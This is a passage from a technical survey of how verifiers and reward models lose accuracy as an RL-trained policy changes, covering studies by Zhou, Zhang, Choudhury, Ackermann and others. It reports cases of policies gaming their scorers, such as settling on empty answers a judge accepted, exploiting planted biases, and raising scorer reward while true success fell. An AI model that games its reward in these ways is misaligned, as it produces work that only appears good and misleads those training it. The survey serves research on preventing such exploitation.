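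Another possible explanation is that strong generators are more likely to make the same mistakes as the verifier. Verifiers in the study often solved the problem themselves and compared the results. On hard problems, 39.1% of the wrongful rejections involved a mistake in the verifier's own solution. A verifier that made the same mistake as the generator could accept a wrong answer. Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B also come from the same model family, unlike Llama-3.1-8B, and Zhou and colleagues mention concurrent work that found verification especially effective across families. A shared model family can't explain a trend that appears for nearly every verifier, but it may have exaggerated the fall from 68% to 17%.

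When Zhou and colleagues used verifiers to filter the answers of strong generators, GPT-4o raised accuracy only slightly more than the small Qwen2.5-7B did, and neither raised it by more than about 10 percentage points. Weaker generators benefited more. On one group of maths problems, filtering with GPT-4o cut Gemma2-27B's lead over Gemma2-9B from 10.3 points to 2.5.

The study prompted 15 general-purpose models to act as verifiers and did not train any of them on weak outputs. The results therefore show that strong models' errors are harder to catch, but do not show whether training on weak outputs makes a verifier worse at catching them.

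In a passage on how verifier errors change during training, Gupta and Joshi write that a verifier's true negative rate falls from 0.68 to 0.17 as the generator gets stronger. Those are Zhou and colleagues' figures for Qwen2.5-72B in maths. The two rates come from separate generators, made by different companies, and neither had trained against the verifier. A single reinforcement learning run may never cover such a large gap in ability. Gupta and Joshi later acknowledge that this evidence comes from outside reinforcement learning.

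### Scorers trained on one model and tested on another

A direct test has to vary the source of the scorer's training data. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) came close in *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model*. They collected solutions to maths problems from two models, Mistral-MetaMath-7B and the stronger DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct. Each model also completed its own partial solutions 16 times from every step, and the outcomes gave about 1.5 million step labels per model. Zhang and colleagues then trained process reward models, built on Llama-3.1-8B, each on data from only one of the two models.

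They tested each scorer by having it pick the best of up to 64 solutions. The table gives the results of their main method on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. The last column is the share of the policy's failures that selection removed, which makes policies of different strength easier to compare.

| Model that wrote the scorer's data | Policy tested | Accuracy, one answer | Accuracy, best of 64 | Failures removed |
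|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-MetaMath-7B | The same model | 29.4% | 41.3% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | The same model | 42.8% | 53.5% | 19% |
| Mistral-MetaMath-7B | DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL | 51.0% | 57.0% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | OpenMath2-Llama3.1-8B | 66.2% | 70.4% | 12% |

The scorers still helped the stronger policies, but by less. The gap was larger on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. There, selection removed 52% and 44% of failures when the scorer scored outputs from its own source model, and 21% when the Mistral-trained scorer scored outputs from DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL.

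It is unclear how much of this loss comes from the training data, because a stronger model's remaining failures are on harder problems and its 64 attempts may include fewer right answers to pick from. The comparison lacks a scorer trained on the stronger policy's own solutions. If such a scorer also removed only 12% of failures, the source of the data would not explain the loss.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the right label has changed with the policy, because the scorer gives lower scores to steps from which only a stronger model could reach the answer. This explanation isn't about surface cues either.

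Their outcome reward model offers a cleaner test because it is trained only on whether the final answer is right, which doesn't depend on who might finish the solution. When the Mistral-trained version chose among Mistral's own solutions, accuracy on MATH500 rose steadily from 34.3% with 4 candidates to 39.3% with 64. When it chose among solutions from DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL, accuracy reached 55.2% with 16 candidates and then fell to 53.4% with 64. On GSM8K it ended at 88.1%, no better than taking a single answer. More candidates mean more chances to include a wrong answer that the reward model overrates, so this pattern is consistent with a model that overrates errors unlike those in its training data, although the 1.8-point drop on MATH500 is only nine problems out of 500.

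The process reward models were less fragile, and Zhang and colleagues argue that their way of computing labels should suit a changing policy. They start from a policy that maximises reward minus a KL penalty. The best such policy has a known form: it multiplies the starting policy's probability for each solution by $e^{\eta r}$, where $r$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and a larger $\eta$ means a weaker penalty. The value of a partial solution $c$ under this best policy $\pi_*$ can therefore be computed from completions by the starting policy $\pi_0$:

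$$v(c) \;=\; \frac{1}{\eta}\ln \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{\eta r}\big] \;=\; -\frac{1}{\eta}\ln \mathbb{E}_{\pi_*}\big[e^{-\eta r}\big]$$

Suppose the starting policy completes a partial solution correctly once in 16 attempts. The ordinary label is its success rate, 0.06. With $\eta = 10$, the value Zhang and colleagues used for the DeepSeek data, the new label is 0.72. A promising step that is difficult for the weak model therefore no longer gets a label near zero. Completions from the fully trained policy would give the same 0.72 by the second formula. Neither formula is right for a half-trained policy, so a team that relabels during training would have to move gradually from one to the other.

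In practice the new labels helped, but no more on unfamiliar policies than on familiar ones, so they seem to be better in general rather than especially robust to a change of policy. With 64 candidates on MATH500, the Mistral-trained scorer beat the version with ordinary success-rate labels by 1.6 points both on Mistral's own solutions and on DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL's. For the DeepSeek-trained scorers, the lead was 2.6 points on the source model's solutions and 2.1 on the stronger model's.

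Models also differ in style. Zhu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Process Reward Model for Generalizable Mathematical Reasoning*, gave several models the same puzzle about five numbers added in pairs. GPT-4o analysed the sums, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model set up equations, and a 1.5-billion-parameter one tried cases and got the answer wrong. Zhu and colleagues argue that a scorer trained on one model's steps will therefore struggle with another's, so they show the scorer similar solved questions and similar labelled steps before it judges. On a benchmark for finding the first wrong step, this raised the average F1 score, which balances performance on flawed and sound solutions, from 59.9 to 65.8. Similar questions alone raised it to 65.0, and similar steps alone to 63.0. Unfamiliar questions may have been a larger problem than unfamiliar styles, although the experiment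 did not vary which models wrote the training data.

### Another model's outputs can be as useful as the policy's own

In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) varied the source of the training attempts. Their reward model reads a software engineering agent's whole attempt to fix a bug, which may exceed 100,000 tokens, and outputs a probability that the fix works. The training labels come from running unit tests. For one comparison, they trained on attempts by the policy itself, attempts by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, or a mixture. They did this for two policies, Qwen3-Coder-Flash and the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Max.

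| Training data | Policy judged | AUC | Calibration error | Tasks solved, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy's own | Flash | 0.785 | 0.148 | 58.6% |
| Claude's | Flash | 0.778 | 0.113 | 58.2% |
| Mixed | Flash | 0.804 | 0.033 | 59.6% |
| Policy's own | Max | 0.727 | 0.067 | 71.0% |
| Claude's | Max | 0.728 | 0.145 | 70.6% |
| Mixed | Max | 0.751 | 0.082 | 70.2% |

AUC here measures how well the scorer ranks working fixes above failed ones, and calibration error is the average gap between the scorer's probabilities and the actual success rate. The mixture gave the best AUC for both policies. For Flash it was also best on the other two measures, but for Max the policy's own data gave better calibration and the mixture solved the fewest tasks. It solved 0.8 points fewer than the policy's own data, which is only four of the 500 test tasks. Shum and colleagues conclude that mixing gives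 a better overall balance, which seems fair for AUC but uncertain for the other two measures.

In the first two rows for each policy, a scorer trained only on Claude's attempts ranked the policy's attempts about as well as one trained on the policy's own, with AUC differences of 0.007 and 0.001. This is evidence against the idea that scorer data must come from the current policy. But Claude Sonnet 4 is a strong model, so its failures were probably not obvious, and the experiment provides little evidence about data from a weak model or an early checkpoint.

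The amount of data mattered more than its source. A scorer trained on 500 attempts from a mixture of sources had a calibration error of 0.481, about seven times that of one trained on 100,000. Some scorers trained on fewer than 5,000 attempts made worse choices as the number of candidates grew. Shum and colleagues attribute this to unfamiliar attempts, which are more likely to appear in a larger pool, where a single badly inflated score can cause a bad choice.

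They also found that how well a scorer picks the best of many candidates is a poor guide to how it will behave in reinforcement learning. Two of their early scorers improved best-of-many results almost equally, by 4.7 and 4.5 points, but one had an AUC 0.095 higher than the other and a calibration error about a third as large. Training went smoothly with that scorer but became unstable and collapsed with the other. Selection is a poor guide because it depends only on which candidate ranks first, whereas a policy update uses every candidate's score. Zhang and colleagues' tests on stronger policies used selection, so they could have missed a loss of accuracy that would matter in training.

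### Frozen scorers during reinforcement learning

The rise-and-fall curves in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, come from frozen scorers with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues optimised against each scorer either by reinforcement learning or by picking the best of $n$ samples. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fitted the gold reward:

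$$R_{\text{best of } n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the scorer and differ between the two methods. If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, for example, the best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = 2$, which corresponds to choosing from about 150 samples. Larger scorers and more comparisons gave higher gold rewards.

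Best-of-$n$ selection draws all its samples from the starting model and never updates the policy, yet the true quality of the chosen sample eventually falls as $n$ grows. Stale scorer data can't explain this fall. A fall in true quality during reinforcement learning therefore doesn't by itself show that the scorer's data are too old, because a scorer with too little data or too few parameters would produce the same curve.

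The problem comes up again in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025), which trained agents to do household tasks in a text-based game, such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. In each round, the current policy played 10,000 games. Choudhury labeled each action with the average outcome of the games that included it, and trained a 3-billion-parameter process reward model to predict these labels. Reinforcement learning then trained the policy against the frozen reward model, with a penalty for moving away from the policy that had played the games.

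In one run, the agent's success rate fell from 82% to 70% after about 400 training steps, while the scorer's reward kept rising. Choudhury suggests that the policy may have moved too far from the scorer's training data, or that the scorer may have had too few games to learn from. To investigate the second possibility, he also trained scorers on 70,000 games. If the decline disappeared with seven times as much data from the same earlier policy, outdated data would be an unlikely cause.

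The published results don't settle this. The curves for 70,000 games appear only in a comparison of two loss functions, which performed about equally well, and no matching curve shows whether the scorer's reward and the success rate diverged. The main results don't settle it either, because the paper attributes the same success rates to 10,000 games in one place and to 70,000 in another.

Some of Choudhury's other results suggest that the problem was too little data. In a second run with 10,000 games, the success rate dropped from 64% to 32% and then recovered, although the scorer stayed the same. If the policy's drift had been making the scorer fail, the scorer would probably have got worse as training went on. Adding information from a reference policy, based on 70,000 of its games, removed the drop and let performance rise steadily for 700 steps.

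An old scorer can also help a newer policy more than it helps the policy whose games it was trained on. The first scorer was trained on games played by the starting policy. When it picked the best of 16 candidate actions at each turn, that policy's success rate rose from 64.9% to 67.9%. For the next policy, which had already trained against this same scorer, the rate rose from 73.9% to 84.3%, probably because the newer policy offered better candidates.

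Choudhury trained several scorers on separate parts of the data, hoping that they would disagree once the policy began to exploit one of them. Instead, all their scores kept rising. Errors caused by small random samples should differ between scorers, so this suggests that the scorers shared a weakness. It could have come from their training data, which all came from games by the same earlier policy, or from their shared architecture.

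Refitting the scorer each round coincided with further progress. Success rates levelled off within each round but rose again in the next, from 73.9% after the first to 85.8% after the second and 88.1% after the third. But each new scorer also learned from a better policy's games, which contained more successes, so its advantage may not have come from freshness alone. A proper test would need four scorers, one for each combination of policy (old or current) and training set size (10,000 or 70,000 games). Gupta and Joshi also cite PRIME, a study in which an offline process reward model lost accuracy during training.

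### A frozen judge that stayed accurate

The judge in Agnihotri and Kapoor's experiment had none of these problems. Its average reward stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the policy's true accuracy throughout the run, with no sign of a widening gap. Over the run, the policy's average answer length on the held-out test grew from 837 to 1,056 tokens. The answers of a policy trained with the answer key lengthened by about as much, so the extra length was probably real reasoning and not a way to get higher rewards from the judge.

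An answer key doesn't explain the result, since the judge never saw one during training. The labelled answers used for calibration set only two numbers, $a$ and $b$, in a formula that adjusts the judge's raw probability $p$:

$$r = \sigma\!\left(a \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + b\right)$$

With a positive $a$, this formula can shift or stretch the scores but never change their order, so the judge could not learn to rely on surface flaws in the calibration answers when ranking new ones. Its ability to tell right from wrong came from pretraining and from earlier training on general decisions, with no reward-model data. A scorer of this kind has almost no policy-specific training data that could become outdated. By contrast, Choudhury's scorers and Zhang and colleagues' scorers learned what a good step looks like from a single model's outputs.

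A control run supports the view that the judge's stability came mostly from pretraining. Agnihotri and Kapoor used the same underlying 27-billion-parameter model as an ordinary judge, reading its probability for the word that marks an answer as correct, and calibrated it in the same way. Its rewards were 9 to 13 points too low, about twice the error of the judge with decision training, but that error didn't grow much during training either. Decision training made the scores more accurate, but the stability seems to come from something the two judges had in common.

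The judge was also much stronger than the policy, which is nearly the reverse of Zhou and colleagues' worst case, in which a newer and stronger model generated the answers. Even in a run on problems that the policy mostly failed, the judge approved only 9% to 10% of wrong answers, a true negative rate of about 90%. Gupta and Joshi report a similar dependence on the judge's ability from another study, where judges with an accuracy of 81% or less left the policy worse than it started and judges with at least 92% improved it. A lab training its strongest model does not have a judge 15 times larger than that model.

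The use of maths problems may also have helped, because a capable judge can often solve them itself and compare answers, which is harder with a long program or an essay. The result also comes from a single run per reward, with a judge built by the company where both authors work.

The other main doubt is whether the run was long enough. In the studies that Gupta and Joshi survey, policies usually took more than 100 updates to exploit a scorer. One policy settled on empty answers, which its judge accepted, within about 170 steps. With a fine-tuned judge, reward and true quality diverged near step 450. In an experiment with eight planted biases, policies began to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two. Step counts aren't strictly comparable between systems, because learning rates and batch sizes differ. But Choudhury's agent began to decline only after about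 400 steps, and a run that stopped at 100 would have shown no sign of it.

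## Correcting old data by reweighting

A team can refit its verifier or reward model for the current policy without collecting new labels by using importance weighting, a standard technique in statistics. This gives an old response more influence on the new fit if the current policy is more likely than the old one to generate it, and less if it is less likely.

### How importance weighting works

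Suppose an old policy wrote short summaries 80% of the time and long ones 20%, and the current policy does the reverse. A reward model has an average loss of 0.2 on short summaries and 0.8 on long ones. Its average loss is then 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32 on the old policy's summaries and 0.68 on the current policy's.

The team can calculate the 0.68 from the old summaries alone. It multiplies the loss on each summary by a weight equal to the summary's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the old one. Short summaries get a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and long ones get 0.8/0.2 = 4. The weighted average over the old data is 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 4 × 0.8 = 0.68.

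The same calculation works for any loss $\ell$, as long as the old policy $\pi_1$ gives some probability to everything that the current policy $\pi_i$ writes:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_i}\big[\ell(y)\big] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_1}\!\left[\frac{\pi_i(y)}{\pi_1(y)}\,\ell(y)\right]$$

To refit the scorer, the team minimises the weighted average loss instead of the plain one.

### Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling

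Ackermann and colleagues apply this idea to preference data in a method they call Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling (OCRM). Each training example is now a pair of responses, so its weight contains both probabilities:

$$w(x, y_c, y_r) \;=\; \frac{\pi_i(y_c \mid x)\,\pi_i(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_1(y_c \mid x)\,\pi_1(y_r \mid x)}$$

If the current policy is three times as likely to write the chosen response and half as likely to write the rejected one, the pair gets a weight of 1.5. The formula leaves out the probability that a judge prefers $y_c$ to $y_r$, because a judge's choice between two given texts shouldn't depend on which policy wrote them. The new reward model then minimises

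$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} w_j \Big[-\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x_j, y_{c,j}) - r_\theta(x_j, y_{r,j})\big)\Big]$$

In theory, the team should refit the reward model after every policy update. That would take far too much computation, so OCRM works in blocks:

1. The team fits a reward model in the standard way, with all weights equal to 1.
2. It trains the policy against this reward model with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that relies on a value model, until the policy has generated 100,000 samples.
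3. It computes the weight of every old pair under the current policy.
4. It fits a new reward model to the same pairs and labels, using these weights.
5. It makes the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty.
6. It resets the value model and the optimiser's state, and returns to step 2.

The fifth step is included because the new reward model should be most accurate near the current policy, not near the starting model. The sixth step is necessary because the old value model predicts rewards from a reward model no longer in use.

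Refitting takes fairly little time. In one of their timed runs, computing the weights took about 10 minutes and fitting the reward model took 42, while each block of PPO took 169. A run of three blocks took 653 minutes in total, 19% longer than ordinary PPO with the same number of samples.

### Why exact weights are too noisy

Ackermann and colleagues prove that exact weights lead to the best reward model for the current policy if the dataset is large enough. Let $\tilde\theta$ be the parameters from the weighted fit, $\theta^{*}$ the best possible parameters for the current policy, $W$ the largest possible weight and $C$ the largest possible loss on one pair. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

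$$\mathcal{L}^{\pi_i}(\tilde\theta) - \mathcal{L}^{\pi_i}(\theta^{*}) \;\leq\; 4W\,\mathfrak{R}_N \;+\; W C \sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}$$

The Rademacher complexity $\mathfrak{R}_N$ measures how well this type of reward model can fit random noise in $N$ examples. It shrinks towards zero as $N$ grows, and so does the second term. But both terms are proportional to $W$, because a single pair with a large weight can strongly affect the whole fit. If $W$ doubles, the team needs four times as many pairs to keep the second term unchanged.

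With the 278,496 pairs in the language experiments and $\delta = 0.05$, the second term of the bound is about $0.005\,WC$, where $W$ is the largest weight. The loss can never exceed $C$, so the bound is uninformative once $W$ passes about 195.

Language models produce much larger weights than that, because small changes at each token add up over both responses. If the current policy makes each of 200 tokens 5% more probable, the log ratio is almost 10. A log ratio of 10 gives a weight of about 22,000. Exact weights average 1 over the old policy's outputs, so the total weight of 278,496 pairs should be around 278,496. A single pair with a weight of 22,000 would account for about 8% of that total, and a dozen such pairs could determine most of the fit.

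### How much correction survives flattening

A common remedy is to flatten the weights by raising each one to a power $\eta$ between 0 and 1. Flattened weights vary less, but they no longer give the current policy's true loss. Setting $\eta = 1$ applies the full correction, while $\eta = 0$ removes it by weighting every pair equally. Ackermann and colleagues used $\eta = 0.001$ in all their main language experiments, which turns the weight of 22,000 into 1.01. At that setting, a pair needs a log ratio of 693 to get a weight of 2.

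They also replaced the old policy's probability in the denominator with a mixture of 90% old and 10% current. This caps the ratio at 10 before flattening, so no pair could have a final weight above 1.0023. Weights can fall further below 1 than they can rise above it, and a pair with a log ratio of −100 gets about 0.90. The correction therefore mostly applies a slight discount to pairs that the current policy would almost never generate.

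Ackermann and colleagues justify their exponent by saying that it roughly gives the geometric mean of the per-token ratios, since responses in their chatbot experiments have 106 tokens. But the geometric mean requires an exponent of 1/106, or about 0.009, for one response and about 0.005 for both responses in a pair. Their exponent is five to nine times smaller. Even an exponent of 0.009 would give the pair in the example a weight of only about 1.1.

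The theorem's guarantee requires exact weights, so it doesn't extend to these experiments. With $\eta = 0.001$, more data would bring the reward model close to the best one for the *old* policy. Exact weights did work in the toy experiment with four hidden units, where refitting every 200,000 samples brought the policy close to the optimum in three rounds, whereas ordinary PPO stagnated. But the toy problem is two-dimensional, and its old and new outputs overlap far more than a language model's responses do.

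### Results

Ackermann and colleagues tested OCRM mainly on summaries of Reddit posts. They used an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model to label the training pairs and later to measure the policy's win rate, the share of the policy's summaries that scored higher than the dataset's reference summaries.

The experiments on Pythia 1B, a small open model, used three random seeds, each with its own starting model and preference dataset. PPO reached an average win rate of 62.9%. OCRM reached 71.4% after refitting the reward model once and 73.6% after refitting it twice. The standard deviations across seeds were between 1.7 and 2.9 points, so a gain of more than 10 points is unlikely to be chance. OCRM reached 71.4% with 200,000 samples, while PPO used 300,000, so longer training doesn't explain the gain.

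Refitting also raised the win rate in single runs on other models. With two refits, it rose from 80.5% to 89.6% for Qwen 2.5 1.5B and from 64.9% to 79.8% for Pythia 6.9B, trained with GRPO. On chatbot instructions, the gains were only about 3 points. When GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold reward model as both labeller and judge, the win rate on summaries rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. Each further refit helped less. In one run, a third refit raised the win rate from 71.7% to 74.4%, and a fourth raised it to 74.9%.

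### Do the weights produce the gain?

OCRM changes several things at once, and because its weights are so close to 1, the reweighting may not explain the improvement. Ackermann and colleagues tested some of the other changes separately on a single seed. PPO alone reached 59.6%, and resetting the value model raised this to 60.0%. Moving the KL reference while keeping the original reward model raised it to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with one refit and 71.7% with two.

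The moved reference alone therefore achieved 7.9 of the full method's 12.1-point gain. The remaining 4.2 points, or 1.1 compared with one refit, are not much larger than the typical variation between seeds. They also can't be credited to the weights alone, because refitting the reward model may change its mistakes even if every pair has a weight of 1, and a policy that had begun to exploit the old mistakes would then have to find new ones.

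A run with a refitted but unweighted reward model would separate these explanations, but neither the main text nor the appendix includes one. The nearest substitute is a test of different exponents, again on Pythia 1B and with one refit:

| Exponent $\eta$ | Weight at log ratio 10 | Weight at log ratio −50 | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.01 | 0.95 | 74.3% |
| 0.003 | 1.03 | 0.86 | 70.0% |
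| 0.01 | 1.11 | 0.61 | 74.3% |
| 0.03 | 1.35 | 0.22 | 72.2% |

Every exponent beat PPO, which reached 64.4% in the same test. But the win rates show no trend across exponents, and they vary about as much as they do between seeds. If the weights were responsible for the gain, a correction 30 times as strong (on the log scale) should have visibly raised or lowered the win rate.

A later paper by some of the same researchers strengthens the case against the weights. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained policies on the same summarisation task with GRPO, moving the KL reference at regular intervals and never refitting the reward model. The table compares win rates from the two papers.

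| Model | PPO (2025) | OCRM, two refits (2025) | GRPO, fixed reference (2026) | GRPO, moved reference (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

For Pythia 1B and 2.8B, moving the reference was enough to match or exceed OCRM. The comparison isn't exact, because the 2026 runs used a different algorithm and a carefully tuned penalty strength, while the 2025 Pythia runs used a default value. That default may also explain why PPO did so badly on Pythia 2.8B. If so, the 28-point gain there overstates what OCRM adds. For Qwen, moving the reference didn't help at all in 2026, but OCRM gained 9 points in 2025, so refitting may have contributed something, although that result comes from one seed.

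### Why moving the reference helps

One might expect a moved reference to be nothing more than a weaker KL penalty. For a reward $r$ and penalty strength $\beta$, the best policy multiplies the reference model's probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales them. If each block of training reaches this optimum and the next block starts from there, the policy after $i$ blocks satisfies

$$\pi_{i+1}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_1(y \mid x)\, e^{\,i\, r(x,y)/\beta}$$

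A single run with the original reference and a penalty of $\beta/i$ has the same optimum as moving the reference. But in the 2026 experiments, no fixed penalty, however weak, did as well. Gradually reducing the penalty to $\beta/i$ worked better than fixing it, but still did not match moving the reference. The steps training takes seem to matter, as well as its theoretical optimum.

As an explanation, Ackermann and colleagues propose in the 2026 paper that the policy settles among responses that the reward model scores more accurately. They sampled responses from the policy throughout a run, labelled them with the gold reward model, and measured the frozen reward model's loss on these labels. Each time the reference policy was updated, the reward rose quickly and levelled off. The policy's gradients shrank only after that, and the reward model's loss on the current responses fell with them.

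They argue that exploited errors tend to be sharp peaks, where a small change to a response changes the reward a lot. Long training against a nearby reference leads the policy towards flatter regions. Their proof assumes continuous actions and a true reward that varies smoothly, and neither assumption fits text well. The proof also doesn't rule out flat regions where the reward is wrong. Even so, in their measurements, a scorer's accuracy on current outputs recovered without any change to the scorer or its training data.

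### Why less frequent refitting did better

In 2025, Ackermann and colleagues compared refitting the reward model after every 10,000, 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 samples. The longest interval gave the best final score and a better score for the same KL divergence. Shorter intervals had an advantage only early in training. This suggests that outdated reward models were not the main problem, because refitting more often should then have helped.

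They attribute this to resetting the value model at each refit, which leaves PPO with inaccurate value estimates until the value model has relearned. The value model's loss stayed high for roughly the first 20,000 samples, so a policy with a new reward model every 10,000 samples would never have had an accurate value model.

This probably isn't the whole explanation. The 2026 experiments used GRPO, which has no value model, and longer intervals between reference updates generally did better there too. In those experiments, the reward model's loss fell only late in each interval, so a short interval would end before the reward model improved. Refitting every 10,000 samples also updates the KL reference 30 times as often as refitting every 300,000, which restrains the policy less. The 2025 experiment therefore can't show whether frequent refitting is harmful in itself.

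### Adapting to new outputs without labels

Reweighting uses the current policy only to calculate probabilities. A team can also generate new responses from that policy and train the scorer on them without human labels.

Dou, Liu and colleagues, in *Alleviating Shifted Distribution in Human Preference Alignment through Meta-Learning*, do this with a method called MetaRM. They noticed that a reward model's scores for different responses to the same prompt grew closer together during training, and concluded that it was losing its ability to tell them apart. MetaRM samples $k$ responses to each prompt from the current policy and measures how far apart their scores are:

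$$J(\theta) \;=\; \frac{2}{k^2}\sum_{a<b} \sigma\big(\,|r_\theta(x, y_a) - r_\theta(x, y_b)|\,\big)$$

Each training step first moves the parameters temporarily in the direction that increases $J$, to $\theta' = \theta + \lambda\nabla J(\theta)$. It then computes the gradient of the ordinary preference loss on old labelled pairs at $\theta'$, and uses that gradient to update the original $\theta$. For a small $\lambda$, the loss at $\theta'$ is approximately

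$$\mathcal{L}(\theta') \;\approx\; \mathcal{L}(\theta) + \lambda\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta)\cdot\nabla J(\theta)$$

The extra term is lowest when a training step that improves the fit to the old preferences also spreads out the scores of new responses. Dou and colleagues interpret this as learning more from the old pairs that help separate new responses, so MetaRM indirectly reweights the old data.

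$J$ has a weakness: it increases with any gap between two responses' scores, even if the worse response scores higher. Because of the absolute value, scores of 3 and 1 count the same as scores of 1 and 3. Only the old labels indicate which response should score higher, and they are for different responses. A trained policy also gives more uniform answers, so a reward model that gives them similar scores may be working correctly. Dou and colleagues measured the similarity of responses to harmlessness prompts at 0.07 before reinforcement learning and 0.47 after ordinary PPO.

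MetaRM nevertheless improved the policy over several rounds. Human judges preferred the policy's responses to the starting model's on 48% of harmlessness prompts after the first round and 72% after the third, but the share then fell to 68%. On summaries, it peaked at 77% in the fourth round and fell to 69% in the fifth. Each comparison used only 100 prompts, but the late decline appeared in all three tasks, whether people or GPT-4 judged the responses.

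In its best round, MetaRM also beat ordinary PPO, winning 54% of summary comparisons and losing 27%. But PPO's reward model was not refitted each round, so the extra rounds may explain part of the lead. MetaRM's reward model was about as accurate on held-out old pairs as one trained the ordinary way, but this result does not show that it scored the new responses more accurately.

### Pseudo-labels from agreement

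Lang, Huang and Li (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*, guess the missing preference labels for the policy's answers. They first train a reward model and a policy in the usual way. The policy then answers each instruction 10 times, and a separate model groups the answers that mean the same thing. If at least half fall into one group, the method labels the answer with the highest reward in that group as preferred and a random answer from outside it as rejected. They then train a new reward model on these pairs and the human-labelled data, and use it to train a new policy from the original starting point.

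A second version, which uses no guessed labels, treats two answers to the same instruction as two views of the same content. It trains the reward model's internal representation to keep what the answers share and discard surface differences.

In human evaluations on 805 instructions, ordinary PPO won 55.1% of comparisons with an older OpenAI model. The version with guessed labels won 57.4%, and the other version won 56.5%. These gains are small, and the guessed labels carry little information. Only 59% of them agreed with the simulated annotator that Lang and colleagues used as a reference, where chance would give 50%. Labels from the existing reward model agreed with it 56% of the time.

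Agreement between answers is also an unreliable measure of quality. If the policy makes the same mistake in six out of 10 answers, the method labels the mistake as the better answer. The method rejects most open-ended instructions, such as a request for a biography, because the answers differ too much, but a learned reward model is most useful for these tasks. The preferred answers averaged 510 characters and the others 449, so the new reward model may have learned to favour length.

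Ackermann and colleagues reimplemented the version with guessed labels and compared it with OCRM. On summaries with Pythia 1B, their reimplementation averaged 57.1%, below PPO's 62.9%, and its results varied widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of 9.7 points. It beat PPO in only one of the four settings they tried. They changed the grouping model and lowered the threshold from five answers to four, so this isn't an exact replication, but it suggests that the method is fragile.

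### What reweighting cannot correct

Reweighting can't add examples of mistakes that the old policy never made. In the earlier example of a reward model that scores summaries by length, reweighting would give more weight to the longest old summaries, at 80 words, as the policy moves towards 150. Longer is still better at 80 words, so the refitted line would still slope upwards.

Reweighting works only slightly better with a few examples of a mistake than with none. A mistake that the old policy made once in 100,000 responses would appear five or six times in the old dataset. If the current policy makes it in one response out of 10, exact weighting would multiply the weight of each example by about 10,000, so five or six labels would have to represent a tenth of the current policy's output. Flattening the weights would avoid relying so heavily on those labels, but only by leaving the mistake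 almost as rare in the training data as before.

The method also requires the old policy's probability for every response, which Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. A team usually doesn't have these probabilities for responses written by people, by a commercial model or by an unknown mixture of models. WPO, a method that trains a policy directly on preference pairs without a reward model, avoids this requirement by weighting by the current policy's probability alone. Ackermann and colleagues show that this is correct only if the old policy was equally likely to write every response. In their experiments, WPO beat its unweighted counterpart in three of six settings.

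Reweighting changes how much a label counts but not the label itself. This works for preferences between finished responses, but not for value labels, which change with the policy. In the earlier example of the clever substitution, a larger weight would only make the scorer fit the outdated 20% success rate more closely. A team that had saved the old completions could reweight those to estimate the new success rate. But with 16 completions per step, of which perhaps three succeeded, the estimate would depend almost entirely on the weights of those three.

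## Collecting new labels in rounds

Reweighting can't supply examples of mistakes that the old policy never made, so a team eventually needs new labels. In iterated training, the team repeatedly samples responses from its latest policy, has people or a model label them, refits the scorer, and trains the policy against the new scorer.

*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a formal version. In round $t$, the current policy writes two answers to a new prompt, a judge picks one, and the pair joins a dataset $\mathcal{D}^{(t)}$ that holds every pair since the first round. The team then fits a new reward model:

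$$r^{(t+1)} = \arg\min_r \big\{\ell(r, \mathcal{D}^{(t)}) - \alpha\, J^{\star}(r;\pi_{\mathrm{cal}})\big\}$$

Here $\ell$ is the usual preference loss, and $J^{\star}$ is the best result any policy could achieve under $r$. Subtracting $J^{\star}$ favours reward models that rate some kind of response very highly, which encourages the next policy to try responses that few labels cover. The calibration policy $\pi_{\mathrm{cal}}$ fixes the zero point of the scores. Without it, adding a constant to every score would raise $J^{\star}$ and leave the loss unchanged.

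Collecting labels in rounds limits the age of the newest examples. Suppose a run of 1,000 updates stops after every 250 to collect labels and refit the scorer. The newest examples are never more than 250 updates old, and their average age is 125. With a frozen scorer, the maximum would be 1,000 and the average 500. Halving the interval halves these ages but doubles the number of collections. The rest of the dataset keeps ageing, though. After $t$ rounds of equal size, the newest examples make up only $1/t$ of the data, which is a quarter after four rounds and under 7% after fifteen.

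### From Atari games to chat assistants

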